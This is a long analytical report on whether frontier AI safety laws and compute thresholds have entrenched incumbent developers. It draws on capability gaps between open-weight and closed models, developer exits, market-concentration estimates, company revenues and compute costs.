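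Alibaba got near the frontier earlier but has not kept pace as well. Its July 2025 model scored 145.8 on the ECI, just below o3, which was then three months old. The preview of Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2 in April 2026, level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months before. These scores have wide margins of error, so the difference between three months and eight could partly be noise.

xAI took a different route, and spent heavily on computation. Its Grok-3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 FLOP, as Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) records. Grok 4, which followed in July 2025, scored 147.4 on the ECI, level with o3. So an entrant, and not one of the incumbents, was first across the threshold that American lawmakers had chosen.

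Grok-3 is also the only early case of an entrant training a model of that size while an American rule covered it. Musk announced in early January 2025 that the main training was complete, and the executive order remained in force for more than two weeks afterward. The rule evidently did not stop xAI, but it only required reporting, and the reports were confidential, so outsiders can't tell how burdensome it was.

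xAI no longer exists as a separate company. It merged with the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined business in February 2026. Epoch AI now lists the developer as SpaceXAI. The mergers matter because California's SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue, as the law firm Steptoe notes. SpaceX and X take xAI far above the law's limit, and its training runs take it above 10^26 FLOP, so it has to meet the heavier duties that most entrants escape.

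xAI has also slipped. Only Claude Opus 5.5 ranked above K3.1 Pro in October 2026, so no Grok model had reached 55 by then. Compliance is unlikely to be the reason, because the slip began before SB 53 took effect. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that observers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and that some suspected xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements.

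Amazon was the last to reach the frontier. Raschka found that Ergo was 175 days behind the leaders when Amazon published its weights on 1 December 2026. Amazon had trained its own language models since 2023, had more money than any startup, and owned one of the largest stocks of AI chips in the world. If it needed three years to get within six months of the leaders, something other than the cost of compliance was holding it back. Amazon also owns a large stake in Anthropic, so it may have been in no hurry.

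### How far behind are the followers?

Raschka put Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, 93 days behind the proprietary leaders on 3 December 2026. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. K3.1 Pro's gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, counting from when Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. It then grew by a day every day because nobody released a better open-weight model. Moonshot's customers could use the model online from 23 October, when the gap was 52 days.

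In cybersecurity the gap looks about twice as long. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

The two estimates differ for several reasons. Barry was writing before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights, so he compared an older follower with the leaders. He also measured only the ability to find and exploit software flaws, where a follower can trail badly even if it is close on general knowledge or everyday coding. Raschka's scores come from a general index of tests, which followers have strong reasons to do well on because customers read the scores.

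How far behind open models appear depends heavily on whether the test data is public. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, compared models on 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine with public data and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private data. One would expect this difference if some developers train for the public tests.

Artificial Analysis provided another example on 27 October 2026, when it revised its index so that 60 per cent of it consisted of private tests or tests with secret answers. Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an automatically written French news summary, reports that twelve models with published or promised weights lost 12 to 16 points, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. The best closed model's lead over the best model with weights already published grew from 12 points to 26, although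 no model had become worse. Artificial Analysis emphasised a gap of 3 to 12 points, but that figure included K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had promised but not yet published.

The table lists estimates since 2024. They are based on different tests, so it's safer to compare estimates from the same source than to treat the column as a single series.

| Date | Follower | Gap | Tests | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
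| July 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days | General | Raschka |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days | General | Raschka |
| October 2025 | Best open-weight models, average | 3 months | General | Epoch AI |
| Most of 2025 | Leading open-weight models | 6 to 10 months | Cybersecurity | AISI |
| January to May 2026 | Best open-weight models, average | 4 months | General | Epoch AI |
| 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months | Cybersecurity | AISI |
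| July 2026 | Moonshot's K3 | 95 days | General | Raschka |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Cybersecurity | Barry |
| November 2026 | Moonshot's K3.1 Pro | 64 days | General | Raschka |

These figures come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which runs its own cyber evaluations. AISI's estimates suggest that followers narrowed the gap in cybersecurity between 2025 and 2026. On general tests, Epoch AI's average gap widened slightly, from three months to four.

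Researchers disagree even about when the gap was widest. An online tracker, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, matches DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and gets a record gap of 9.8 months. By its measure, the gap has since shrunk to between 2 and 3.5 months. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, matched V3 with GPT-4o, which was then just over seven months old. The LessWrong post found that the gap was smallest only a month after V3, when R1 came out, and has widened since. Both findings could be right, because R1 added step-by-step reasoning, which V3 lacked and OpenAI had introduced only in autumn 2024. But the estimates depend heavily on which older model one picks as the match.

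All of these figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, not entrants with incumbents. Llama 3.1 came from Meta, an incumbent. xAI's best models were closed at launch, so the figures group them with the leaders' models. The figures also leave out the leaders' private models, as Raschka acknowledges.

For judging entrenchment, when the gap changed matters more than how large it is. General gaps of two to four months were normal both before and after August 2025. The followers behind these figures in 2025 and early 2026 were mostly Chinese developers whose models probably fell below the compute thresholds, so the heavier duties are unlikely to have caused even the small increase in Epoch AI's average.

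### How many developers have crossed the thresholds?

Epoch AI has identified 33 models that probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The list runs to about mid-2025. The count below groups the models by developer and release date.

| Period | Developers first above 10^25 FLOP | Total so far | Developers first above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
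| 2023 | OpenAI, Google, Inflection | 3 | None |
| 2024 | Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, xAI, Zhipu (now Z.ai), ByteDance, Nvidia, Aramco | 11 | None |
| First half of 2025 | Huawei | 12 | xAI; possibly Anthropic |

Alibaba probably became the thirteenth in September 2025 with Qwen3-Max, which Epoch AI puts at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, an estimate it labels speculative. The entry for Anthropic above 10^26 FLOP is just as uncertain. It is based on a guess about the size of Claude Opus 4, and a later Epoch AI table gives no figure for that model.

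Many of the other entries are also rough estimates. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI often infers a model's training computation from its test scores. For models whose computation is known, this method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Mistral Large, estimated at 1.1 × 10^25, could easily be below 10^25. Epoch AI also lists 22 models that it believes are below 10^25 but may be above it.

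Eight of the twelve developers were not incumbents, so the 10^25 level was within reach of outsiders with money. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts the cost of such a model at tens of millions of dollars. Aramco, the Saudi oil company, reached that level without becoming a serious competitor to OpenAI. But all twelve crossed that level before Europe's duties began on 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Their number is therefore almost no evidence of how many companies the duties will deter.

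The list also leaves out the followers that worried the incumbents most. Epoch AI estimates 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.8 × 10^24 for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and 5.8 × 10^24 for Moonshot's K2.5. K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4, which came out six months earlier and used perhaps 86 times as much computation. Epoch AI considers these estimates accurate only to within a factor of ten, and figures two and a half times as high would put all three models above the European threshold. If the estimates are about right, though, a company could approach the frontier while staying below the threshold, which would help entrants that want to avoid the heavier duties. It would also mean that most of the best-known successful entrants probably never had to bear those duties, so their success doesn't show whether entrants can.

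One reason is that the thresholds count only the computation used in training. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, explain that a developer can get more out of a smaller model by using more computation for each answer. A hundred to a thousand times more computation per answer can replace about 99 per cent of the training computation. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the AI Act does not address computation used in this way.

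There is less evidence about which models have passed 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the Californian and New York laws. Pistillo and Villalobos knew of none at the end of 2024. Brookings later wrote that SB 53's threshold was several orders of magnitude above current training runs and that no current model met it, though it still expected the law to cover five to eight companies, four of them the incumbents. Epoch AI, however, estimates that training Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26. These estimates are better supported than Brookings's claim because they draw on xAI's statements about its hardware and training time.

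No comparable count exists for 2026, because the leading developers have mostly stopped disclosing the data needed for one. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 depending on investment. Moonshot's K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, may well have crossed 10^25. If it did, Moonshot, a startup, would have reached the systemic-risk category after Europe's duties took effect, and its response to them would be better evidence than any of the early entries.

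### Who gave up

Inflection had as good a start as any entrant. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind, started it with two partners in 2022, and it raised $1.3 billion in June 2023. The next month it signed the White House commitments alongside the incumbents. In November it announced a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, which made it one of the first three developers at that level. Four months later Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of his staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, largely to license Inflection's models. The remaining company turned to selling AI services to businesses.

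Adept, which former Google and OpenAI researchers founded in 2022 to build software agents, made a similar deal in June 2024. Amazon hired its chief executive and much of its team and licensed its technology. Adept said it would have had to focus too much on fundraising to keep building its own large models. In August, Google hired the founders of Character.AI under the same kind of deal, and Character.AI said it would rely more on other companies' models.

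Two other companies stopped without such a deal. The founder of Aleph Alpha, once Germany's main hope for a frontier developer, said in September 2024 that having a European language model was no longer enough of a business to justify the investment. Kai-Fu Lee's Chinese company 01.AI stopped trying to build the largest models in early 2025 and left them to bigger firms.

None of the five publicly blamed safety rules for its decision. Blaming a regulator would have been an easy way to save face, so their silence is mild evidence that the rules were not the main problem. The rules could hardly have been the main problem, though, because Europe's duties were not yet in force and none of the five had a known model near the American threshold of 10^26. Their private reasons may also differ from their public ones.

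Three of these five companies handed their best people to Microsoft, Amazon or Google when no licence existed. Gans warned that licensing would push startups to sell themselves to companies that already had a licence, but these earlier deals make it harder to attribute any similar deal after 2025 to the rules.

### Mistral as a test inside the EU

Mistral is the entrant most exposed to European law, and it has fallen further behind since its early success. Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded it in Paris in April 2023. When it released Mistral Large in February 2024, the company ranked it second to GPT-4 among models developers could use online. GPT-4 was then eleven months old, but few models had matched it.

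Mistral's newest model, Mistral Large 4, came out on 6 October 2026 and has about a trillion parameters. The company described it as competitive with the strongest open models and well ahead of any open model from the US or Europe. But Downing (2026), in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reported that it scored 38 on Artificial Analysis's index, behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. On the revised index it scored 25, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5.

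Mistral's Large 4 was the best model from outside the US and China, and Saillofest (2026), in *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial*, therefore ranks France third in the world. But the model was far behind the leaders. The trade publication LeMagIT, in *Open weight* (2026), judged that it could not rival Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and named its running cost as its worst fault.

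In July 2025 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined dozens of other company heads in asking the EU to pause the AI Act for two years. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules were putting Europe's ambitions at risk. They were describing the effect on European business in general, and did not claim that the Act had delayed a particular Mistral model or made one worse.

Mistral's spending suggests that computation is the tighter limit. The company raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, with ASML as the lead investor, and put much of its effort into its own data centres. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, reports that Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia chips in those centres. xAI had used roughly 100,000 chips, though older ones, for Grok-3 almost two years earlier.

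The timing also counts against the Act as the main cause. Mistral released Large 2 in July 2024 and no further Large model until December 2025. DeepSeek, xAI and Alibaba all overtook Mistral in between, mostly before the European duties applied to anyone. The Act could still have harmed Mistral before its duties applied. The EU's institutions had agreed on its outline in December 2023, so Mistral's investors knew for most of the company's life that duties were coming. No public evidence shows that this cost Mistral money, but such evidence would be hard to find even if it had.

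Large 4 gives a better test than anything before it, because Mistral released it two months after the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties with fines. Whether the systemic-risk duties cover it depends on how much data Mistral used to train it. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each word fragment in the data, and Large 4 uses 49 billion of its parameters at a time. It would therefore cross the threshold of 10^25 FLOP at about 34 trillion fragments, slightly less than Alibaba used for Qwen3. Large 4 is Mistral's largest model yet, and it is near or above the threshold. If the duties were heavy enough to keep a company of Mistral's size away from the frontier, they should have stopped Mistral from building the model and publishing its weights.

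## Has the market become more concentrated?

The market has probably not become more concentrated since 2023, because it now depends less on OpenAI. But much of the share OpenAI lost went to Anthropic, which is also an incumbent, and the entrants have won a far larger share of use than of revenue. Nobody outside the companies has the sales data to calculate a reliable Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a standard measure of concentration, for the whole market, so the answer also depends on which part of the market one measures.

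### Which models software companies use

The most detailed evidence concerns companies that build AI models into their own software and pay by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied two places where such companies buy access. One is OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests from apps to hundreds of models, for which they collected prices from July 2023 and daily use for 2025. The other is Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which supplied records of individual firms' use from July 2023 to June 2025. (Two of the four authors work at Microsoft and a third works partly for Amazon.)

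Very little of this activity took place under binding safety rules. The EU's obligations for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but without enforcement, and California's SB 53 took effect after the period covered by the data.

The supply of models grew quickly. Between January and December 2025, the number of models that had appeared on OpenRouter rose from 253 to 651, and the number of organisations that had created them from 43 to 85. The number of companies running the models for customers rose from 27 to 90 in about a year. These are running totals that include withdrawn models, so they could only rise. Most of the growth came from open-weight models, which 75 of the 85 creators make. The number of creators with closed models has stayed at ten since April 2025.

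The leaders also changed often. Anthropic had about half of OpenRouter's traffic in early 2025, Google had just over 40 per cent by the middle of the year, and DeepSeek peaked at 20 per cent. In late August xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap model for programmers, and later took first place. Its success was partly due to xAI subsidising the price, and users of one popular coding app got the model free. The ten most used models in December accounted for about 60 per cent of traffic, and none had existed in February.

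Concentration among companies can be high even when turnover among models is high. The largest creator's share moved between about 25 and 50 per cent during 2025, and the second's between 15 and 30 per cent, without a clear trend. A leader with 50 per cent contributes 2,500 points to the HHI by itself. If the leader has 25 per cent, the second company 20 per cent and many others the rest, the total could be about 1,500. The market on OpenRouter could therefore have been above the American threshold of 1,800 for high concentration at some times in 2025 and below it at others.

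Demirer and colleagues also calculated an HHI for each type of use. It was close to 8,000 for translation and between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming, health and marketing. The HHI for all uses together was much lower because different companies lead in different uses. If a hospital can't replace a model that is good at health tasks with one that is good at role-play, the narrower figures describe its choices better.

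The paper warns against treating OpenRouter's shares as those of the world market. OpenRouter's customers are mostly young software firms that want to compare models. A large company that has settled on OpenAI doesn't need a marketplace and can buy from OpenAI or Azure, so OpenRouter's data probably understate OpenAI's share and overstate the entrants' shares.

The Azure records can't correct this, because only OpenAI's models were widely used there. In those records, the share of firms using more than one model in a month grew from about 25 per cent in mid-2023 to about 50 per cent in mid-2025, but most of those firms sent over 90 per cent of their traffic to a single model. A firm that used two OpenAI models also counts as using more than one, so the growth is weak evidence of whether firms would leave OpenAI.

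When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, its predecessor's traffic on OpenRouter fell by almost as much as the new model's traffic rose, while other companies' models lost hardly any. Anthropic's customers were upgrading without switching to another company, a habit that an entrant has to overcome with or without safety rules.

### Falling prices

The price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, according to Demirer and colleagues. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis repeated this finding in a 2026 version for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* that uses only the OpenRouter data. A German blog post, *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, reproduces passages in which they give three causes. Developers learned to get the same capability from smaller models, the hardware and software that run models improved, and competition, the only one of the three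 causes that concerns market structure, pushed prices down.

The price difference between open-weight and closed models is more informative. The 2025 study used a regression to compare models with the same test scores, allowing for their age, creator and other features. The natural logarithm of the price was 2.0 lower for open-weight models, so they cost about 13 per cent (*e*⁻²) as much as equally capable closed ones. The study rounds this 87 per cent discount to 90.

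Anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model and sell access to it. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, counted 16 companies offering DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Weighted by use, hosts' prices for open-weight models changed in 10.5 per cent of weeks, compared with 0.9 per cent for closed models.

Closed developers usually kept a model at its launch price for as long as they sold it, and released better models at similar prices. Customers switched to the newer models, so the average price paid per million input tokens stayed near $1 throughout 2025. The leading developers seem to compete with each other on quality and don't need to match the cheapest alternative.

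OpenAI has since competed harder on price. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes part of OpenAI's recovery, after it fell behind Anthropic, to "aggressive price cuts".

### Many users, little revenue

Open-weight models have low prices, so their developers' market share is much smaller when measured by revenue than by usage. Nagle and Yue examined OpenRouter from May to September 2025, when it handled just under 1 per cent of the market by their estimate. Open-weight models processed 21 per cent of the tokens there but brought in 4 per cent of the revenue.

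(The share of tokens is less certain than it looks. Demirer and colleagues put it at 45 per cent in August 2025, falling to 25 per cent by December, although their own introduction says it was always below 30. Nagle and Yue never have it above 30 per cent. All of these figures make open-weight models a minority.)

The table uses Nagle and Yue's figures for one week in September 2025. They calculated revenue by multiplying tokens by listed prices, so their revenue figures include money that went to companies hosting other developers' models. The shares are calculated here from their rounded amounts.

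| Developer | Revenue on OpenRouter, week of 14 September 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $2.70 million | 62% |
| Google | $831,000 | 19% |
| OpenAI | $359,000 | 8% |
| xAI | $348,000 | 8% |
| DeepSeek | $76,000 | 2% |
| Other open-weight models among the top ten developers | $66,000 | 2% |

These shares give an HHI of about 4,300, more than twice the threshold for high concentration. Three incumbents received 89 per cent of the revenue. Google and Anthropic together had four-fifths of the revenue, but little more than half of the tokens at around that time. One week of data from a small marketplace can't represent the world market, and OpenAI's 8 per cent is surely far below its worldwide share. But the token and revenue shares come from the same customers on the same platform, so the choice of customers doesn't explain the gap between them.

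Nagle and Yue found it puzzling that so many customers paid for closed models when an open-weight one was cheaper and did better on standard tests. If all of those customers had switched, average prices would have fallen by more than 70 per cent. Extrapolated to the whole market, the saving would have been about $24.8 billion in 2025. Their possible explanations include the trouble of switching, trust in familiar brands and reluctance to use foreign models, none of which involves safety rules. A simpler explanation, also unrelated to safety rules, is that the tests overstate how good open-weight models are, since these models do worse when the questions are private. If so, the true saving would be smaller.

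### An HHI without sales data

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), a preprint from Wuhan University, seems to provide the missing figure for the whole market. It reports that the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 per cent and DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13 per cent. Du concludes that the market is correcting itself and that regulators have less reason to intervene.

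Du's data include no sales or usage figures from which to calculate market shares. They consist of list prices for 318 models on one day in March 2026, Epoch AI's records of how developers trained their models, and 62 past prices Du gathered by hand. Du acknowledges that without transaction volumes the shares had to be "proxy-based", but never explains what the proxy was, so nobody can check the shares or tell whether they measure tokens, revenue or something else.

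The result also depends almost entirely on one company. OpenAI's 65 per cent share accounts for 4,225 of the index's 4,558 points in 2023, and its 34 per cent share accounts for 1,156 of the 2,086 points in 2026. OpenAI's contribution therefore fell by 3,069 points, more than the 2,472-point fall in the whole index. If the unknown proxy for market share overstated OpenAI's early share or understated its later one, much of the decline would disappear.

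DeepSeek's 13 per cent would be reasonable as a share of tokens on OpenRouter, but it is about seven times the share of revenue that DeepSeek's models earned there in September 2025. The proxy in Du's index may therefore reflect use better than revenue, but that is a guess.

Du's label for the latest figure of 2,086, "moderately concentrated", is out of date. It comes from the 2010 US merger guidelines, which applied it to markets between 1,500 and 2,500. The 2023 guidelines lowered the threshold for high concentration to 1,800, so a figure of 2,086 now indicates high concentration. Even if every market share in the preprint were right, the market would have gone from extremely to highly concentrated.

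The preprint's price data, which are easier to trace, show the prices of cheap and mid-range models halving every 1.1 and 1.55 years respectively, while prices at the top follow no steady trend. Some of this contrast comes from how Du sorted the models. Most of the flagship group cost over $5 per million input tokens, so a flagship whose price dropped below $5 would tend to leave the group instead of lowering its average. The group also has only 12 observations. Du's best evidence of competition at the top is a single case from January 2025, when DeepSeek offered its reasoning model R1 for $0.55 while OpenAI charged $15 for o1. Du infers that OpenAI's price reflected market power rather than cost, but R1 may have been cheaper to run, and DeepSeek may have accepted losses to win customers.

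### Revenue in 2026

Company accounts give a firmer picture of the top of the market. The table combines figures from several reports. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) and Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) drew on the filing for Anthropic's stock market listing. The OpenAI figures come from 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of reports by Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal. Amounts marked "about" are calculated from growth rates in these reports and the Straits Times reports.

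| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2025 | about $3.8 billion | about $1.4 billion |
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | about $11.5 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $16.95 billion |
| Operating result, second quarter of 2026 | loss of $10.1 billion | profit of $974 million |
| Operating result, third quarter of 2026 | loss of $10.9 billion | loss of $567 million |

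OpenAI's share of its combined revenue with Anthropic fell from 74 to 37 per cent in a year. 凤凰网 explains that Anthropic counts all sales of its models through cloud companies as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own portion of some such sales. Adjusting for this difference would narrow Anthropic's lead but is unlikely to undo so large a swing.

The companies' combined revenue grew about fivefold over the same year, from $5.2 billion to $27 billion a quarter. Whether their share of the market also grew depends on the market's total size, and estimates of that vary widely. Nagle and Yue tried three methods for 2025 and got $35.1 billion, $42.7 billion and $60.4 billion. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report from an investor in Anthropic, puts businesses' spending on AI at $177 billion in 2026, more than four times the previous year's. If the two companies' whole market grew at that rate,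 their joint share would have risen by between zero and 30 per cent of its earlier level. This is only a rough check, because half of OpenAI's revenue comes from consumers, whom Menlo leaves out.

There is better evidence that many developers compete below the leaders than that the leaders have moved further ahead. This is because comparable revenue figures for DeepSeek, Mistral and Moonshot are scarce, and Google, Meta and Amazon earn most of their money from other products. By the end of 2025, dozens of developers were offering open-weight models at prices close to the cost of running them. The leaders already earned far more than these developers on OpenRouter, and Anthropic's revenue has grown about twelvefold since. The leaders have not moved as far ahead in capability, because Moonshot was within about three months of the best public models in December 2026.

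The leading developers have also lost ground to each other. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reported in August 2026 that payment data from Ramp, a corporate card issuer, showed the balance among American businesses moving back towards OpenAI. OpenAI's business sales then doubled in the third quarter, but by the end of November its growth had stopped again. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, put annualised revenue at $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and 20 per cent below OpenAI's hopes. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) also linked the stall to a weak new model.

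Some of the slowdown may have affected everyone. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) used Ramp's data and found that American businesses' spending on AI rose by only 1.65 per cent in October.

If one company still dominates any large part of the market, it is most likely the consumer part. OpenAI's finance chief said the company has 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million subscribers, 杨 (2026) reported in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*. Its consumer sales rose by 20 per cent in the third quarter. These figures show that ChatGPT is huge but don't show its market share, because many people use several chatbots and rivals count users differently.

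A last measure of concentration is which company has the best model. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each led for roughly a year, according to Demirer and colleagues. Since spring 2024 the lead has changed hands more often, and by smaller margins. Most customers don't buy the best model, which limits how much the lead matters for market power. In December 2025, 90 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic went to models scoring about 0.6 or less on an index where the best scored above 0.7.

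### Do profits suggest protection?

If rules were protecting the incumbents, their profits should eventually rise, but so far they haven't. OpenAI lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, down from $1.50 in the second. Landymore gives a larger loss for the latest quarter, $13.5 billion. Anthropic's operating margin fell from about 8 per cent to about minus 3 per cent, which Rijo attributes to $5 billion of short-term computing contracts.

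Losses don't rule out market power. A company that expects protection from competition later may spend heavily now to survive until then, and the accounts combine the cost of serving customers with the cost of developing the next model. A year or two of profit, even with training costs included, and without a fall in prices, would be more worrying than anything in the accounts to date.

### The trend and the dates of the rules

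The market is less concentrated than in 2023, mainly because OpenAI lost its dominant position. Concentration has shown no sign of falling further since early 2025. Shares of traffic on OpenRouter showed no trend in 2025, and the revenue figures for 2026 show one incumbent overtaking another.

Most of the decline in concentration came before any law on frontier safety could have affected it much. Even in Du's doubtful series, 92 per cent of the fall since early 2023 had happened by early 2025, and until then the only binding duty had been to report to the American government. The decline was also slowing well before Europe's duties began, so they should not be blamed for the slowdown. The European Commission could not fine developers for breaking its rules on general-purpose AI until the third quarter of 2026, and by then California's law had applied for six months.

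The rules could have protected incumbents even if the HHI fell or stayed level. Entrants might have earned more revenue from their traffic without the duties that began in August 2025, or investors' anticipation of them.

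## How much do compute, capital and talent explain?

Computing power, or compute, is by far the largest cost of becoming a frontier developer, and it was a serious barrier before any safety rule applied. Developers need capital mostly because they have to pay for compute long before revenue from customers covers it. Experienced researchers and loyal customers are scarce too, though entrants have found more ways around those shortages. These barriers are most of the reason so few companies reach the frontier, but safety rules could still add to them.

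### Research and training runs

Epoch AI estimates that xAI spent $490 million training Grok 4, released in July 2025. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026 and reports that the most expensive training run so far cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's did in 2023. Such estimates are uncertain.

The final training run is only a small part of the cost of developing a model. Before it starts, a developer pays for experiments, data generation and models it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

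| Developer | Period | Compute for research and training | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

OpenAI spent 23 times as much as Z.ai and 35 times as much as MiniMax. Almost all of this spending came before Europe's duties began in August 2025, so compliance can't account for the difference.

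A leader has to pay for experiments that fail, while a follower can learn which ones worked from papers, rumours or studying the leader's model. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. Denain and Wu therefore expected followers to spend a larger share on final training runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu accept that three companies are too few to settle the question.

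Efficient training also helps low-budget entrants. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the American nonprofit Ai2 matched Grok 4 on several tests with a model nearly 90 times smaller, mainly by selecting and cleaning its training data. Results like these show that a company can follow the leaders cheaply, but no low-budget entrant has yet taken the overall lead. Doing so probably requires a company to pay for its own failed experiments.

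### Chips, data centres and the money to pay for them

At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using compute equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That was up from about 103,000 two years earlier. Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million and Meta's AI lab 1 million. xAI, the only entrant in the comparison, had about 600,000. The estimates are too uncertain to show whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had more.

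A data centre that draws one gigawatt of power costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their hardware from cloud companies, which spares them the cost of construction but ties them to long contracts.

In November 2026, before its stock market listing, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for infrastructure. It expected about half to fall due before the end of 2030, according to Rubio-Licht's *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the total is conditional or can be terminated. That leaves about $680 billion in firmer obligations, some running to 2045. An amended filing a week later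 raised the total to $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the year from 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023. Josh You calculated in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that it spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Much of that now goes on answering customers' queries, so the total overstates what a newcomer needs to train one good model.

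Commitments of this size favour incumbents because chips and powered sites are scarce. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion in AI in 2026 and still could not buy enough compute to meet demand. A newcomer with as much money as an incumbent may still have to wait behind it for chips and sites.

The contracts are also dangerous for the companies that sign them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that if his growth forecast were off by a single year, "then you go bankrupt" (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, based on an earlier draft of the prospectus, described deals that Anthropic largely cannot cancel. An incumbent that misjudged demand badly enough could fail and leave its capacity to others. But surplus capacity can also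 go to incumbents. SpaceX already rents some of the capacity it built for AI to Anthropic and Google.

Incumbents can also borrow on better terms. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind it. Investors lent $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which profits when more of those chips are used, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. The largest protected portion, $24 billion, carries 5.75 per cent interest, while the unprotected $4.5 billion carries 8.5 per cent.

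The difference of 2.75 points is the most that Broadcom's promise could be worth to those lenders, because they are also repaid first. On $24 billion, that is up to $660 million a year, or 13 times the hypothetical $50 million compliance bill in the earlier five-firm example. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. That is probably right for a company growing as fast as Anthropic, but a startup with little revenue and no chip supplier backing it has much less to offer a lender.

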